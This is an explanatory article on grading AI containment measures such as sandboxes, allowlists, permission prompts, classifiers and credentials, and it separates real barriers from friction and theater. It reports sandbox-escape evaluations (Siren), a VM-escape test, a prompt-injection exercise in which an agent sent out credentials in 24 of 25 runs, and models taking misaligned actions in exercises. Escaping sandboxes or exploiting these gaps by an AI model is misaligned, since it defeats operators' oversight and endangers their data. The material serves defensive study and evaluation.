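# Telling Real Barriers from Friction When Grading AI Containment Measures

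## Containment measures and the difference between a barrier and friction

A containment measure is any control that limits what an AI system can reach or do, or what other people can make it do. Companies rely on these measures most when they deploy language models as agents, which are programs in which a model reads a task, chooses tools such as a command line or a web browser, and acts, often without a person approving each step. An agent that can edit files can also delete them, and one that can send email can send out a customer list. The potential for damage has grown quickly. *How we contain Claude across products*, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports that a year earlier its engineers would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal company service. Such access is now routine there.

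Grading a containment measure means determining what it would take to defeat it and which adversaries could do it. An adversary may be a malicious user, an outsider who manipulates the model through the text and files it takes in, or the model itself. Some measures block a determined adversary, and others only slow one down. Security theater reassures people without meaningfully hindering anyone who is trying to defeat the measure.

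### The main kinds of measure

The easiest measure to put in place is an instruction. A developer writes in the system prompt, the model's standing text, that the model must leave certain files alone, and relies on its training to make it comply. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes instructions alone as "a weak defense" and gives the example of a coding agent that, while fixing a bug, reads a file containing an instruction to disable a security test. The developer's rule and the planted text both reach the model as words, so which one it follows depends on the model.

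A permission prompt stops the agent before a risky action and asks a person whether to allow it. How well this works depends on how carefully the person reads the prompt. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more.

Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make, or how much data it can move, in a given period. Filters and monitors check a model's inputs and outputs or an agent's next action, and they block or report whatever looks harmful. Many filters are classifiers, which are themselves AI models, and they sometimes block harmless things and let harmful ones through. The classifier that can approve commands in Claude Code blocks about 0.4% of harmless ones and lets through about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task.

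Containers and virtual machines restrict the environment the agent runs in. A container isolates a program's files and processes from the rest of a computer. A virtual machine goes further and imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, running on top of software called a hypervisor. People use "sandbox" loosely for either one, and for lighter restrictions that an operating system places on a single program.

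Network rules determine which outside addresses the system can contact. The strict form is an allowlist, which blocks every address not on the list. A tight boundary can also reduce how often people have to approve actions. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox with network access off by default, permission prompts fell by 84%.

Credentials are the keys and passwords that let an agent into other systems. A scoped credential opens one resource for one purpose, and an expiring credential stops working after a set time. Scoping matters even when the network rules are good, because those rules limit which systems the agent can reach but not what it does there. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) gives the example of a gym agent whose operators had limited which service it could call but not whose reservations it could act on.

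Physical disconnection is the most drastic kind of containment. An air-gapped computer has no network link to the outside. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes a proposal by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali for an air-gapped hypervisor named Guillotine, which would hold powerful models behind hardware controls and fail-safes similar to those of a nuclear power plant.

Anthropic's engineers sort most of these measures into two groups. Sandboxes, network rules and withheld credentials set a hard limit on what an agent can reach, while system prompts, classifiers and training only shape what it tends to do. They point out that if a credential never enters the sandbox, nobody can steal it from there, whether the attempt comes from a user, an attacker or a model that has found a creative route to its goal.

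### Barrier and friction

A barrier removes an ability from the adversary for as long as a stated assumption holds, while friction only increases the time, money or skill the adversary needs to use that ability.

Two shops show the difference between a barrier and friction. The first takes the day's cash to the bank every evening, so a burglar who breaks in at night cannot steal it. This relies only on somebody having made the trip that evening. The second locks the cash in a steel drawer, which a burglar can open with a crowbar in ten minutes. The drawer protects the cash only if the burglar lacks the crowbar or the time.

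Suppose an AI agent runs on a machine that holds a confidential one-gigabyte file. If the machine has no network path to the outside, the agent cannot send the file out over the network, however often it tries. If the machine has a path throttled to one megabyte a minute, the transfer takes about seventeen hours. That delay would put off a person at a keyboard but not a program that runs unattended, though it might give a monitor time to raise an alarm.

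Whether a measure counts as a barrier depends on exactly which ability it removes, and this is easy to get wrong. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses. One of these was Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. Anthropic learned from an outsider's report that a user's files could leave through that address and end up in a stranger's account. The allowlist correctly blocked contact with unlisted addresses, but it did not remove the ability to send files out, which was the ability that mattered to the user. Anthropic has since closed the gap, and its engineers now treat an allowlist entry as a grant of every function that an agent can reach at that address.

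The assumption is also part of the definition. A barrier only has to hold while its assumption is true, so a measure can be a barrier even if no attack is strictly impossible. A grader can write down the assumption and check it.

### Work factor

The idea of grading protection by the effort needed to defeat it is much older than AI agents. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described it for computers in a 1975 tutorial on protecting stored information. They took it from analysts of physical security, who compared the effort needed to get around a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. That effort is usually called the work factor.

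Saltzer and Schroeder's example was a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. Somebody typing one guess every five seconds at a terminal would need about 26 days to try them all, and Saltzer and Schroeder thought such a password might be adequate against that person. An attacker whose computer could try a million passwords a second, which they considered realistic for industrial espionage or military targets, would need less than half a second. A work factor therefore means little unless the grader specifies the attacker.

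Saltzer and Schroeder also warned that the principle applies only imperfectly to computers. For many mechanisms, nobody can directly calculate the effort needed to defeat them, because defeating them by systematic attack may be logically impossible. An attacker can get past such a mechanism only indirectly, by waiting for an accidental hardware failure or searching for an implementation error. They thought it very difficult to estimate reliably how long either would take.

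This caveat separates friction from barriers fairly well. One can at least try to compute friction's work factor by multiplying the number of guesses by the time each takes. A barrier has no such work factor, only an unknown amount of searching before somebody finds a mistake. A grader who reports a barrier as infinitely strong has left out that search.

AI has shortened the search for ways out of a virtual machine. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who tried to see whether OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber could escape an ordinary virtual machine. The tester had expected it to get out, and how often it succeeded "removed all doubt". The tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many places to attack, and that even innocuous features add more.

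Anthropic, by contrast, reports that the widely used isolation software held across its products, and that the part that failed was a network proxy its own engineers had written. Its evidence comes from incidents and reported flaws in products in service, while the tester was finding out whether a model skilled at hacking could break the virtual machine itself. The tester's evidence counts for more when grading a measure against a capable adversary. A virtual machine can still be a barrier, but calling it one now requires the demanding assumption that this hypervisor, with these features switched on, contains no flaw the adversary's model can find.

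### Anthropic's guidance of April and May 2026

The distinction between barriers and friction has become more pressing because AI affects the two unequally. *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) states this most plainly. Anthropic published it on April 10, days after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is strong at finding and exploiting software flaws. The advice is about defending ordinary company networks, but it applies directly to measures that contain an agent.

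Measures whose value comes from making an attack tedious, Anthropic writes there, are "much less effective" against an adversary that can grind through the tedious steps. It gives four examples:

- extra hops, meaning additional machines that an intruder must cross on the way to a target
- rate limits
- non-standard ports, where a service listens at an unexpected number in the hope that nobody looks there
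- login codes sent by text message.

On the other side it recommends measures that hold "even when the attacker has unlimited patience", and names three:

- credentials bound to a piece of hardware, so that a stolen password alone opens nothing
- access tokens that expire
- network paths that do not exist, as opposed to paths that are merely inconvenient.

The reasoning fits the 1975 principle. Friction worked partly because skilled attackers were few, charged for their time and got bored. An AI model reduces the effort each tedious step takes and can keep going indefinitely, so the same measure now uses up a smaller share of the attacker's resources. But an attacker still can't use an expired token, however long they keep trying.

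Anthropic says it ordered its advice by which controls it had seen hold and which it had seen degrade. It gives no figures for the seven examples, so they are better read as informed judgment than as measurement. Some of the examples also don't clearly belong in the category where they are listed. An expiring token doesn't stop a thief who uses it before it expires, and a token that lasts a month is a much weaker measure than one that lasts five minutes. A grader can use the list to make a first guess about a measure, but the details of the installation can show that guess to be wrong.

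In May 2026 Anthropic published a guide to "zero trust" for agents, an approach in which no request is trusted merely because it comes from inside the network. According to the summary in jc-aiwiki's *zero trust for ai agents*, the guide suggests asking whether a control makes the attack "impossible, or just tedious" and advises readers, when in doubt, to choose a control that removes a capability over one that throttles it. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a newsletter post that quotes the question in the same words, doubts that friction has lost quite so much of its value, since attackers have to pay for their AI use too.

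Anthropic's announcement of the guide, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), adds that monitoring must now account for attacks that succeed "through persistence rather than exploitation". An adversary can wear down friction through persistence but gets past a barrier by exploiting an error in the software, so a good test has to try both.

### Why a record of careless behavior misleads

Most of a company's evidence about its measures comes from ordinary use, in which nobody is trying to defeat them. For example, an agent misreads a request and starts to delete the wrong folder, and a prompt or a filter catches it. A long record of such catches doesn't prove that the measures would stop an agent that was trying to get past them. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same problem in the commercial systems of their day, many of which had features to prevent mistakes but nothing to stop a determined user.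 They wrote that those features might ensure that any breach was deliberate, but that it would be wrong to claim that such systems provided any security. They also noted that ordinary use rarely touches the improper routes into a system, so the flaws there go unnoticed.

Two of Anthropic's figures show how much results can differ between an overeager model and a deliberate attack. Its command classifier stops about 83% of the actions in which Claude Code oversteps its task, which is a respectable result against a model that is merely overeager. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at the company posed as an outside attacker and induced an employee to run a harmful request in Claude Code. The agent sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The figures come from different tests, so they can't be compared exactly. But Anthropic's explanation applies widely. Its model-level defenses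 depend on what the user intends, and here the request came from a genuine user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to catch. Only limits on the network and on the files the agent could reach would have stopped the attack.

Even without an attacker, stopping careless mistakes is poor evidence that a measure will contain a capable model. Anthropic's engineers write that stronger models make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal. They have seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task. A permission rule that caught every mistake last year's model made has not yet been tested against a model that looks for a way around it.

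The grader first names the adversary and sorts the measures on paper into barriers, friction and theater. The grader then tests them as somebody who knows how they work and wants to get past them, and interprets the results in light of the number of attempts. After that, the grader estimates what it would take to defeat the measures, grades them in combination, and revises the grade as models improve.

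## Choosing the adversary to grade against

A strength rating for a containment measure is meaningless until the grader names the adversary, because the same measure can be adequate against one attacker and useless against another. Saltzer and Schroeder's four-letter password is an example. Security engineers specify the adversary in a threat model. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes a threat model as an account of who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want.

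The adversary is harder to describe for AI systems because different parties, with no particular reason to trust one another, supply the model, its training data and the material it reads. Even the model's designers cannot reliably predict how it will respond to a new input, which adds to the difficulty.

### Three adversaries

Anthropic sorts agent risks by where the harm starts. A user may direct the agent to do something harmful, out of malice or carelessness. An outsider may attack through the tools, files or network connections that the agent uses. Or the model may take a harmful action that nobody asked for. Rescorla's longer list includes dishonest model suppliers and people who tamper with training data. For grading containment, both matter mostly because of what they lead the model to do, so a grader can usually treat them as part of the third case.

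A malicious user has a legitimate account and can rephrase a request as often as the account allows. The user also may not need to defeat the measure. Rescorla considers it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, partly because they can run open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) anyone can download. If an open model is good enough for the user's purpose, switching to it may be the easiest way around a filter.

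The outsider has no account and uses prompt injection, which means putting text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page. When this works, the outsider gains the use of the model's skill and whatever access the user gave the agent, so even an unskilled outsider may be able to carry out a very skilled attack.

Unlike either of these people, the model starts inside the measure and needs no motive beyond finishing its task. Good behavior in testing provides limited reassurance because, as Rescorla points out, a system that behaved properly in tests can still misbehave later.

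The virtual machine in which Anthropic first ran Claude Cowork shows how one measure can earn three different grades. On the user's computer, the agent could see only the folder the user had selected. Suppose the ability in question is reading the user's other files.

- Against a malicious user at the keyboard, the virtual machine is theater. That person can open the other files without the agent. Nobody designed the machine to prevent this, but a bare rating of "strong" would hide the fact.
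- Against an outsider who hides instructions in a document, it is a barrier. The assumption is that a hijacked agent will not find a flaw in the isolation software within one session.
- A model that is skilled at hacking and runs in thousands of sessions makes that assumption hard to defend. If such a model can find a way out by spending enough effort on the search, the machine is only friction against it.

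### What to fix in writing

"A malicious user" could still mean a bored teenager or an intelligence officer, so the grader has to write down the adversary's skill, money, time, number of attempts, parallel copies, knowledge of the defense, starting access and fear of being caught.

Skill, money and time partly substitute for one another, since an adversary who lacks a skill can often buy it. But the price of a tool can mislead when an adversary already has it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives the example of a way to break into a web browser, estimated to cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state agency that already maintains such tools can reuse them many times, so one more attack costs it far less. The statement should list what the adversary already owns as well as what they can spend.

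The number of attempts an adversary makes can greatly change a result. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attempts to attack its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to the defense, the success rate was 5–6%. Grading by the single-attempt rate assumes that the adversary stops after one try.

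Parallel copies save the adversary time. The throttled network path in the earlier example delayed a theft by about seventeen hours. If the limit applies to each session separately, an adversary with twenty sessions needs about fifty minutes.

Starting access can make up for a lack of everything else. An employee with a valid login has already passed measures that an outside professional would spend weeks trying to get past. A model with a command line inside the sandbox is in a similar position.

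An alarm deters only attackers who fear being caught. When RAND asked experts how feasible various attacks were, their estimates had to include whether the attacker would be willing to accept the costs and risk. An employee could lose a job or go to prison, while an anonymous outsider in another country may risk very little. It would be unwise to assume that a model has any such fear. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had taken misaligned actions during cybersecurity exercises. The models stayed focused on the exercises and never tried to conceal what they had done. The lack of concealment makes monitoring easier, but it also suggests that the prospect of leaving evidence did not deter the models.

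### How much the adversary knows

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs included among his requirements for military ciphers that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle by assuming that the adversary knows how a defense works and making its security depend on a small secret such as a key. Saltzer and Schroeder included the same idea among their design principles in 1975.

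The principle is practical because designs leak through former employees, published documents and copies of the product, and replacing a design takes far longer than replacing a key. It suits AI agents well. Anthropic has published the code for Claude Code's sandbox so that others can audit it, and adversaries can read it too. The model may also be able to inspect the machine it is running on. Anthropic's engineers note that in the first version of Cowork, the agent didn't know it was in a sandbox. A grader should give no credit for the agent's not knowing, because a capable model might work it out.

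But the principle only grants the adversary knowledge of a defense's design, and some researchers grant much more. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, examine a published attack on software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker was a doctor or nurse who supposedly had complete access to the detection model and knew all or part of the hospital's access logs. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get into software the IT department runs and hide the many queries the attack needs.

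They also did the arithmetic for the version with partial knowledge, which required the attacker to know 30% of a week's log, or about 24,700 access requests. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140 requests. The attack might become realistic with help from somebody in IT, but that person could bypass the detection software entirely.

A reasonable rule is to assume that the adversary knows everything that is the same in every installation of the measure. For details specific to one installation, such as its keys, logs or file names, the grader should ask how this adversary would learn them. If learning a detail would require access that makes the attack unnecessary, it is too harsh to assume the adversary knows it.

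### RAND's five categories

Graders can base their human adversaries on an existing framework. For its 2024 report on protecting model weights from theft, RAND consulted experts and defined five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to the protection of research know-how and reproduces the five definitions unchanged.

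| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; for the insider, significant access |
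| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from a variety of professions | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

Each category includes the capacities of the ones before it. RAND treats them as thresholds on a continuum and acknowledges that a single scale simplifies attackers who differ in several ways. RAND put insiders and criminal syndicates together in OC3, the most mixed category, because robust defense against either takes a comparable investment, even though the specific measures only partly overlap.

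Even OC1 adversaries, at the bottom of the scale, can do harm. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judged several kinds of attack feasible at every level, including exploiting exposed credentials and configuration errors. These attacks require little sophistication because they rely mainly on the defender's mistakes.

The scale describes people who want to steal something from an organization, so it fits malicious users and outsiders but not the model. A model's only budget is its token budget, the amount of text it may process in one attempt, and it starts inside the organization. The scale's definitions also specify the number of people and weeks but not which AI tools those people have. One professional with several weeks and a strong model may be able to do much more than RAND envisioned in 2024, so a grader who writes "OC2" should add which models that professional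 can use.

### Siren: a model that is tempted but not hostile

Anthropic built an evaluation called Siren to measure how often a model with no hostile aim leaves its sandbox because something outside would help it finish its work. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes giving models routine tasks inside sandboxes that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, with something useful outside.

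The Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) describes the design in more detail. Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. Each scenario pairs an ordinary operations task with bait outside the sandbox, such as a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The task description may pressure the model to hurry or to search for what it needs, but it never includes a request to leave the sandbox or permission to use anything outside it. A second, hardened sandbox around the first protects real systems, and the models run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

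The newest models tested, the Claude 5.5 family and Mythos 5.2, reached outside or tried to in 21–32% of scenarios. They went on to use what they found without reasonable authorization, which Siren measures separately, in 0.6–1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for the older Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better, though its researchers think training on respecting boundaries may have contributed.

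Anthropic then tried some simple deployment measures. One was to explain in the system prompt what kind of sandbox the model was in, what it was allowed to access, and that it should stop and report if it lacked a permission. 杨 reports that this alone reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by 68–96%, to about 2% or less in the newest models. When Anthropic also added a tool for reporting sandbox flaws and the classifier that checks commands before they run, unauthorized use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

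Those are impressive results for measures that cost so little, and companies that deploy agents have good reason to copy them. But the explanation in the system prompt did not close a single hole in any sandbox. What it changed is easiest to see by splitting the chance of an escape in two:

chance of escape = chance that the model tries × chance that a try succeeds

The explanation reduces the first factor. If a model reaches outside in 25% of scenarios, a 96% reduction brings that to 1%. The second factor stays the same because the flaws are still there. O’Rahilly and Kaviani describe the question as changing from "can it escape" to "will it?"

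An adversary who is determined to get out always tries, so the first factor is 1 whatever the system prompt says, and only the second factor matters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested that factor by telling models to escape, and found that advanced models could reliably get out of sandboxes that had common configuration errors. The 96% reduction measures willingness to escape, so a company could not use it as evidence that its sandbox would withstand an attack.

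A persistent adversary can also take control of a normally well-behaved model. A malicious user can ask for the escape directly, and an outsider can plant text that overrides the rules. Sometimes the assignment alone is enough to lead a model to attempt an escape. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that cybersecurity evaluations favor persistence and creativity in working around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. A model that reached outside in 2% of 10,000 runs would do so 200 times. According to 杨, Anthropic cautions that Siren's rates are not probabilities of harm in real use and that its mitigations don't replace configuring a sandbox correctly and patching its flaws.

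### How strong an adversary to assume

Researchers disagree about how capable an adversary the grader should assume, and some argue for the worst case. Anish Athalye and colleagues studied defenses against evasion attacks, in which an attacker alters an input so that a model misclassifies it. Most of the defenses only obscured the information that existing attacks used to find a weakness, and an attacker who understood this could easily get past them. As Eykholt and colleagues quote them, Athalye and colleagues concluded that "it is not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially".

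People who design a measure may be tempted to assume an adversary who falls just short of defeating it. RAND says known attacks are a poor guide to what the strongest adversaries can do, because most advanced operations go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many never become public.

Eykholt and colleagues think the worst-case approach has nevertheless held back useful defenses. They say reviewers expect a new defense to protect an isolated model almost perfectly against both present and future attacks, and reject anything less. This discourages researchers from working on protections for the system around the model. All 31 evasion defenses in a widely used IBM toolbox either filter the model's inputs or try to make the model more robust. But an attacker usually has to send many unusual queries before an attack works, and a monitor could notice them. Assuming that the adversary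 can query freely rules out monitoring without testing it.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, argues that it is harder to specify an adversary in a way that allows comparison for language models than for image classifiers. Researchers who attacked image classifiers often agreed on a limit, such as changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The limit was artificial, but it let them compare defenses. An attacker of a language model may usually send any text, and in some studies may even retrain the model. If the adversary can do anything, every defense fails and a buyer can't tell which one to choose.

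Limiting the adversary makes it possible to measure progress, but it doesn't make the problem easy. Even the restricted version for images remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

For containment, the right adversary depends on what the grader is claiming. If the grader calls a measure a barrier, the fair test is against an adversary who knows the design and has plenty of patience and money. Friction always fails against an unlimited adversary, whether it would delay a real one by ten minutes or ten years, so grading it requires limits on the adversary's time and money. Eykholt and colleagues have the better argument on friction.

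Limits on the assumed adversary should come from facts about the real one. A grader can reasonably restrict what a nurse knows because nurses cannot see the whole log, but should not limit the adversary to a hundred attempts just because the filter has held for a hundred. Where a mistake would have serious consequences, the grader can grade the measure again against an adversary one RAND category higher. If the grade drops a lot, it depends heavily on having guessed the adversary correctly.

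### An adversary statement for a coding agent

Suppose a company with 200 developers uses a coding agent on its private source code. Each session runs in its own container on the company's servers and can contact only a few sites that distribute software packages. The company wants to keep source code and credentials from leaving. With invented figures, its adversary statement might look like this:

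| | Malicious user | Outsider acting through inputs | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | A developer leaving for a competitor | A thief who plants text in a public software package | The deployed model, working on its assigned task |
| RAND category | OC3, as an insider | OC2 | None |
| Skill | Good programmer, no experience of attacks | Security professional with a commercial AI model | As measured on hacking tests with safeguards off |
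| Money | $1,000 | $10,000 | The token budget of each session |
| Time | Four weeks | Six weeks to prepare, one session to act | Up to eight hours a session |
| Attempts | 50 | 500 sessions that load the package | 20,000 sessions a year |
| Parallel copies | 5 | 50 | 200, with no contact between them |
| Knowledge of the defense | The design and the company's settings | The design but not the settings | Public documentation and anything visible from inside |
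| Starting access | An account and the source code | Only the text that the agent reads | A command line inside the container |
| Fear of being caught | High | Low | None assumed |

The developer can already read the source code without the agent, so the container gets no credit for keeping the code from them. The outsider's text might turn the model against the company, so the grader should also test the model with a direct instruction to escape. A rate like Siren's cannot replace that test. The statement excludes OC4 and OC5 operations, so the grade will not apply to them.

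## Sorting measures before testing: what stops nobody, what slows, what blocks

A grader who has described the adversary in writing can sort most measures before anyone attacks them. The sorting is rough and a test may overturn it, but it takes little effort and can save weeks of attacking a measure that no real adversary would need to defeat. The grader should look first for measures that stop nobody.

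### Security theater

Bruce Schneier introduced the term "security theater" in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear*. Popik's *Security Theater* quotes him describing countermeasures that provide "the feeling of security instead of the reality". His later version, in Mother Jones' *Security Theater* (2009), applies the term to measures that leave people feeling safer but no better protected. His example is the photo ID check in an office building lobby. He wrote that nobody had ever explained how confirming that a visitor owns a photo ID makes the building safer.

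*In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) partly defends security theater. Schneier described a maternity ward where newborns wore electronic bracelets that set off an alarm if a baby passed through the doors. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, or one in 375,000, while one in 145 died in infancy. Schneier thought the bracelets mainly calmed the parents, which was reasonable because they felt less safe than they were. He made the same case for tamper-resistant packaging on medicines after the poisoning scares of the 1980s. Theater does harm when it makes people feel safer than they are, and he thought politicians and companies usually use it this way.

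This defense rarely helps a containment measure. It applies when people overestimate a risk and reassurance doesn't lead them to take more risks. But people who trust a containment measure tend to give the agent more access, so false reassurance increases what they stand to lose. Calming nervous customers may have commercial value, but it shouldn't raise the measure's grade.

Schneier's 2007 definition also depends on purpose, since he was writing about security designed mainly to reassure, but a grader should go by effect. The bracelets trigger an alarm, so they would cause an abductor at least some trouble, whatever the hospital's reasons for buying them. Conversely, people who install a useless measure often sincerely believe it works.

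### The airport tests of 2015

The best-known test of a measure that critics had called theater took place at US airports. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that Department of Homeland Security investigators posing as passengers carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. In one test an alarm went off, but the screener who patted the investigator down still missed the fake device. Officials confirmed the count to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*.

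The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, had defended itself after an earlier failure. Its administrator, John Pistole, told Congress in 2013 that the testers were "super terrorists" who knew the agency's protocols exactly and could hide things better than any real terrorist. If that was also true in 2015, the testers behind the 67 failures were much more capable than the adversaries the checkpoints normally face.

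It was not true in 2015. Roth (2015), the department's inspector general, told a Senate subcommittee in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings* that the testers were auditors from his office "without any special knowledge or training". They tested eight airports, fewer than the "dozens" first reported, and the results were consistent at all of them. Roth said they found "layers of security simply missing". These testers belong near the bottom of RAND's scale of attackers.

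Even so, the result doesn't quite prove that the checkpoints were theater, because the tests couldn't count the people who never tried. A smuggler who is caught goes to prison, a risk the auditors didn't face. The screeners caught 3 of 70, or about 4%, and a 4% chance of prison may be enough to put some people off. A checkpoint that performs this badly is weak friction against people who fear capture, but it makes an attempt almost no harder for anyone else.

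Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* describes a government review of covert tests at forty airports, where screeners did worse when outside contractors ran the tests than when local TSA staff did. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and some airports struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognize. TSA headquarters neither required airports to follow the resulting recommendations nor tracked whether they did.

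The amount a defender spends on a measure is also no evidence of how much it hinders an attacker. Roth testified that the TSA had invested over $550 million in screening checked baggage since 2009 without improving it.

### The password rules that NIST withdrew

In 2003 Bill Burr, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote the advice that made passwords annoying, which was to mix letters, numbers and special characters and to change the password every 90 days. Fourteen years later he told the Wall Street Journal, "Much of what I did I now regret" (Reilly, 2017, *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong*).

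Password complexity rules add less protection than they would if people chose passwords at random. Eight random lower-case letters give 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible passwords, and eight random characters from the 95 on a standard keyboard give about 32,000 times as many. But NIST's *Strength of Passwords* gives the example of a user who would have chosen "password" and who, when a site demands a capital letter, a number and a symbol, chooses "Password1!". An attacker who knows this habit needs only a few more guesses. Complexity also doesn't help against the many attacks that involve no guessing, such as tricking somebody into typing a password on a fake site.

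Meanwhile, the rules burden users every time they create or remember a password, and some respond by writing it down somewhere unsafe. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* now forbids both composition rules and routine password changes, although a site must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. It instead requires at least 15 characters where a password is the only protection, a check against a list of common passwords, and a limit on failed attempts.

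The rules became theater because of how users responded to them. Any desk calculation can miss such responses. The figure of 32,000 is arithmetically correct, but real users don't behave the way the calculation requires.

NIST has also stopped accepting a kind of login approval that resembles an agent's permission prompt. A person compared two codes and pressed a button to approve the login. Attackers sent repeated requests until the person approved one to make them stop, and many people approved without comparing the codes. NIST now requires the person to transfer the code from one device to the other, which is hard to do without paying some attention.

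### Red-teaming and permission prompts

Critics have accused AI developers of theater too, most prominently over red-teaming, in which people or models attack a system to find its flaws. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied six exercises on models from 2023 and earlier, including GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk comes close to security theater.

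The six exercises had little in common besides the name. Some experts worked for six or seven months, while crowdworkers and members of the public had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to focus on whatever was easiest to break. Developers published examples of the harmful behavior in only half the cases. All six found problems, but none led a developer to withhold the model.

That last fact is weaker evidence than it appears, since a developer can fix a problem and then release the model. Feffer and colleagues also found that, in every case, red-teaming turned up harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. It was therefore useful for finding flaws, but offering it as proof of safety was theater. Red-teaming does not contain a model by itself, but it matters here because many claims about containment rely on it.

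Developers' methods have changed a great deal since then, but similar complaints continue. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red-teamers spend most of their effort finding flaws in individual models and too little studying how models, users and their surroundings interact. Testing a containment measure mostly means testing those surroundings. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that automated methods have made red-teaming harder to distinguish from ordinary safety benchmarks. A buyer who reads that a vendor "red-teamed" its sandbox still has to ask which tests the vendor ran.

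Permission prompts are a clearer case, because Anthropic has measured how people respond to them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic had reported earlier. Most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they are willing to say no when they read what they are shown.

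A research firm tested whether people notice danger by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline "approval fatigue". The classifier that approves commands in place of the user blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

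Anthropic was arguing for its classifier, and the testers were not protecting their own files. People may well check a command more carefully when it threatens their own work, but the difference would have to be very large to turn 13.6% into a strong defense. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that skips the prompts, so many users no longer see them.

### Four desk tests

A grader can sort most measures by answering four questions, before anyone attacks them. The grader should answer each question for a named adversary and a named ability.

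If an adversary would gain nothing from a measure's removal, the measure offers no protection against that adversary. Removing a permission prompt, for example, wouldn't help a malicious user, because that user is the one who clicks "approve".

How much a measure blocks can depend on which other measures are in place. In Anthropic's study, human review stopped 143 dangerous commands when it was the only defense. The classifier would have caught all but 6 of those, so with the classifier running, removing human review would have let through only 6 more commands out of 1,053. But if two locks secure the same door and either one would hold, removing one at a time makes both look worthless. The grader should therefore remove overlapping measures together as well as separately.

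**Would patience alone defeat it?** The grader imagines the adversary repeating the simplest possible action and works out how long success would take. Suppose a six-digit login code expires after ten minutes and an attacker can make one guess a second. That allows 600 guesses at a million possibilities, or a 0.06% chance of success. But if the attacker can request a new code every ten minutes, the chance of having guessed one passes 50% after about eight days. NIST's rules prevent this by limiting consecutive failures and not letting a new code reset the count. People call both delays and firm limits on attempts "rate limits", but only a firm limit stops a patient attacker.

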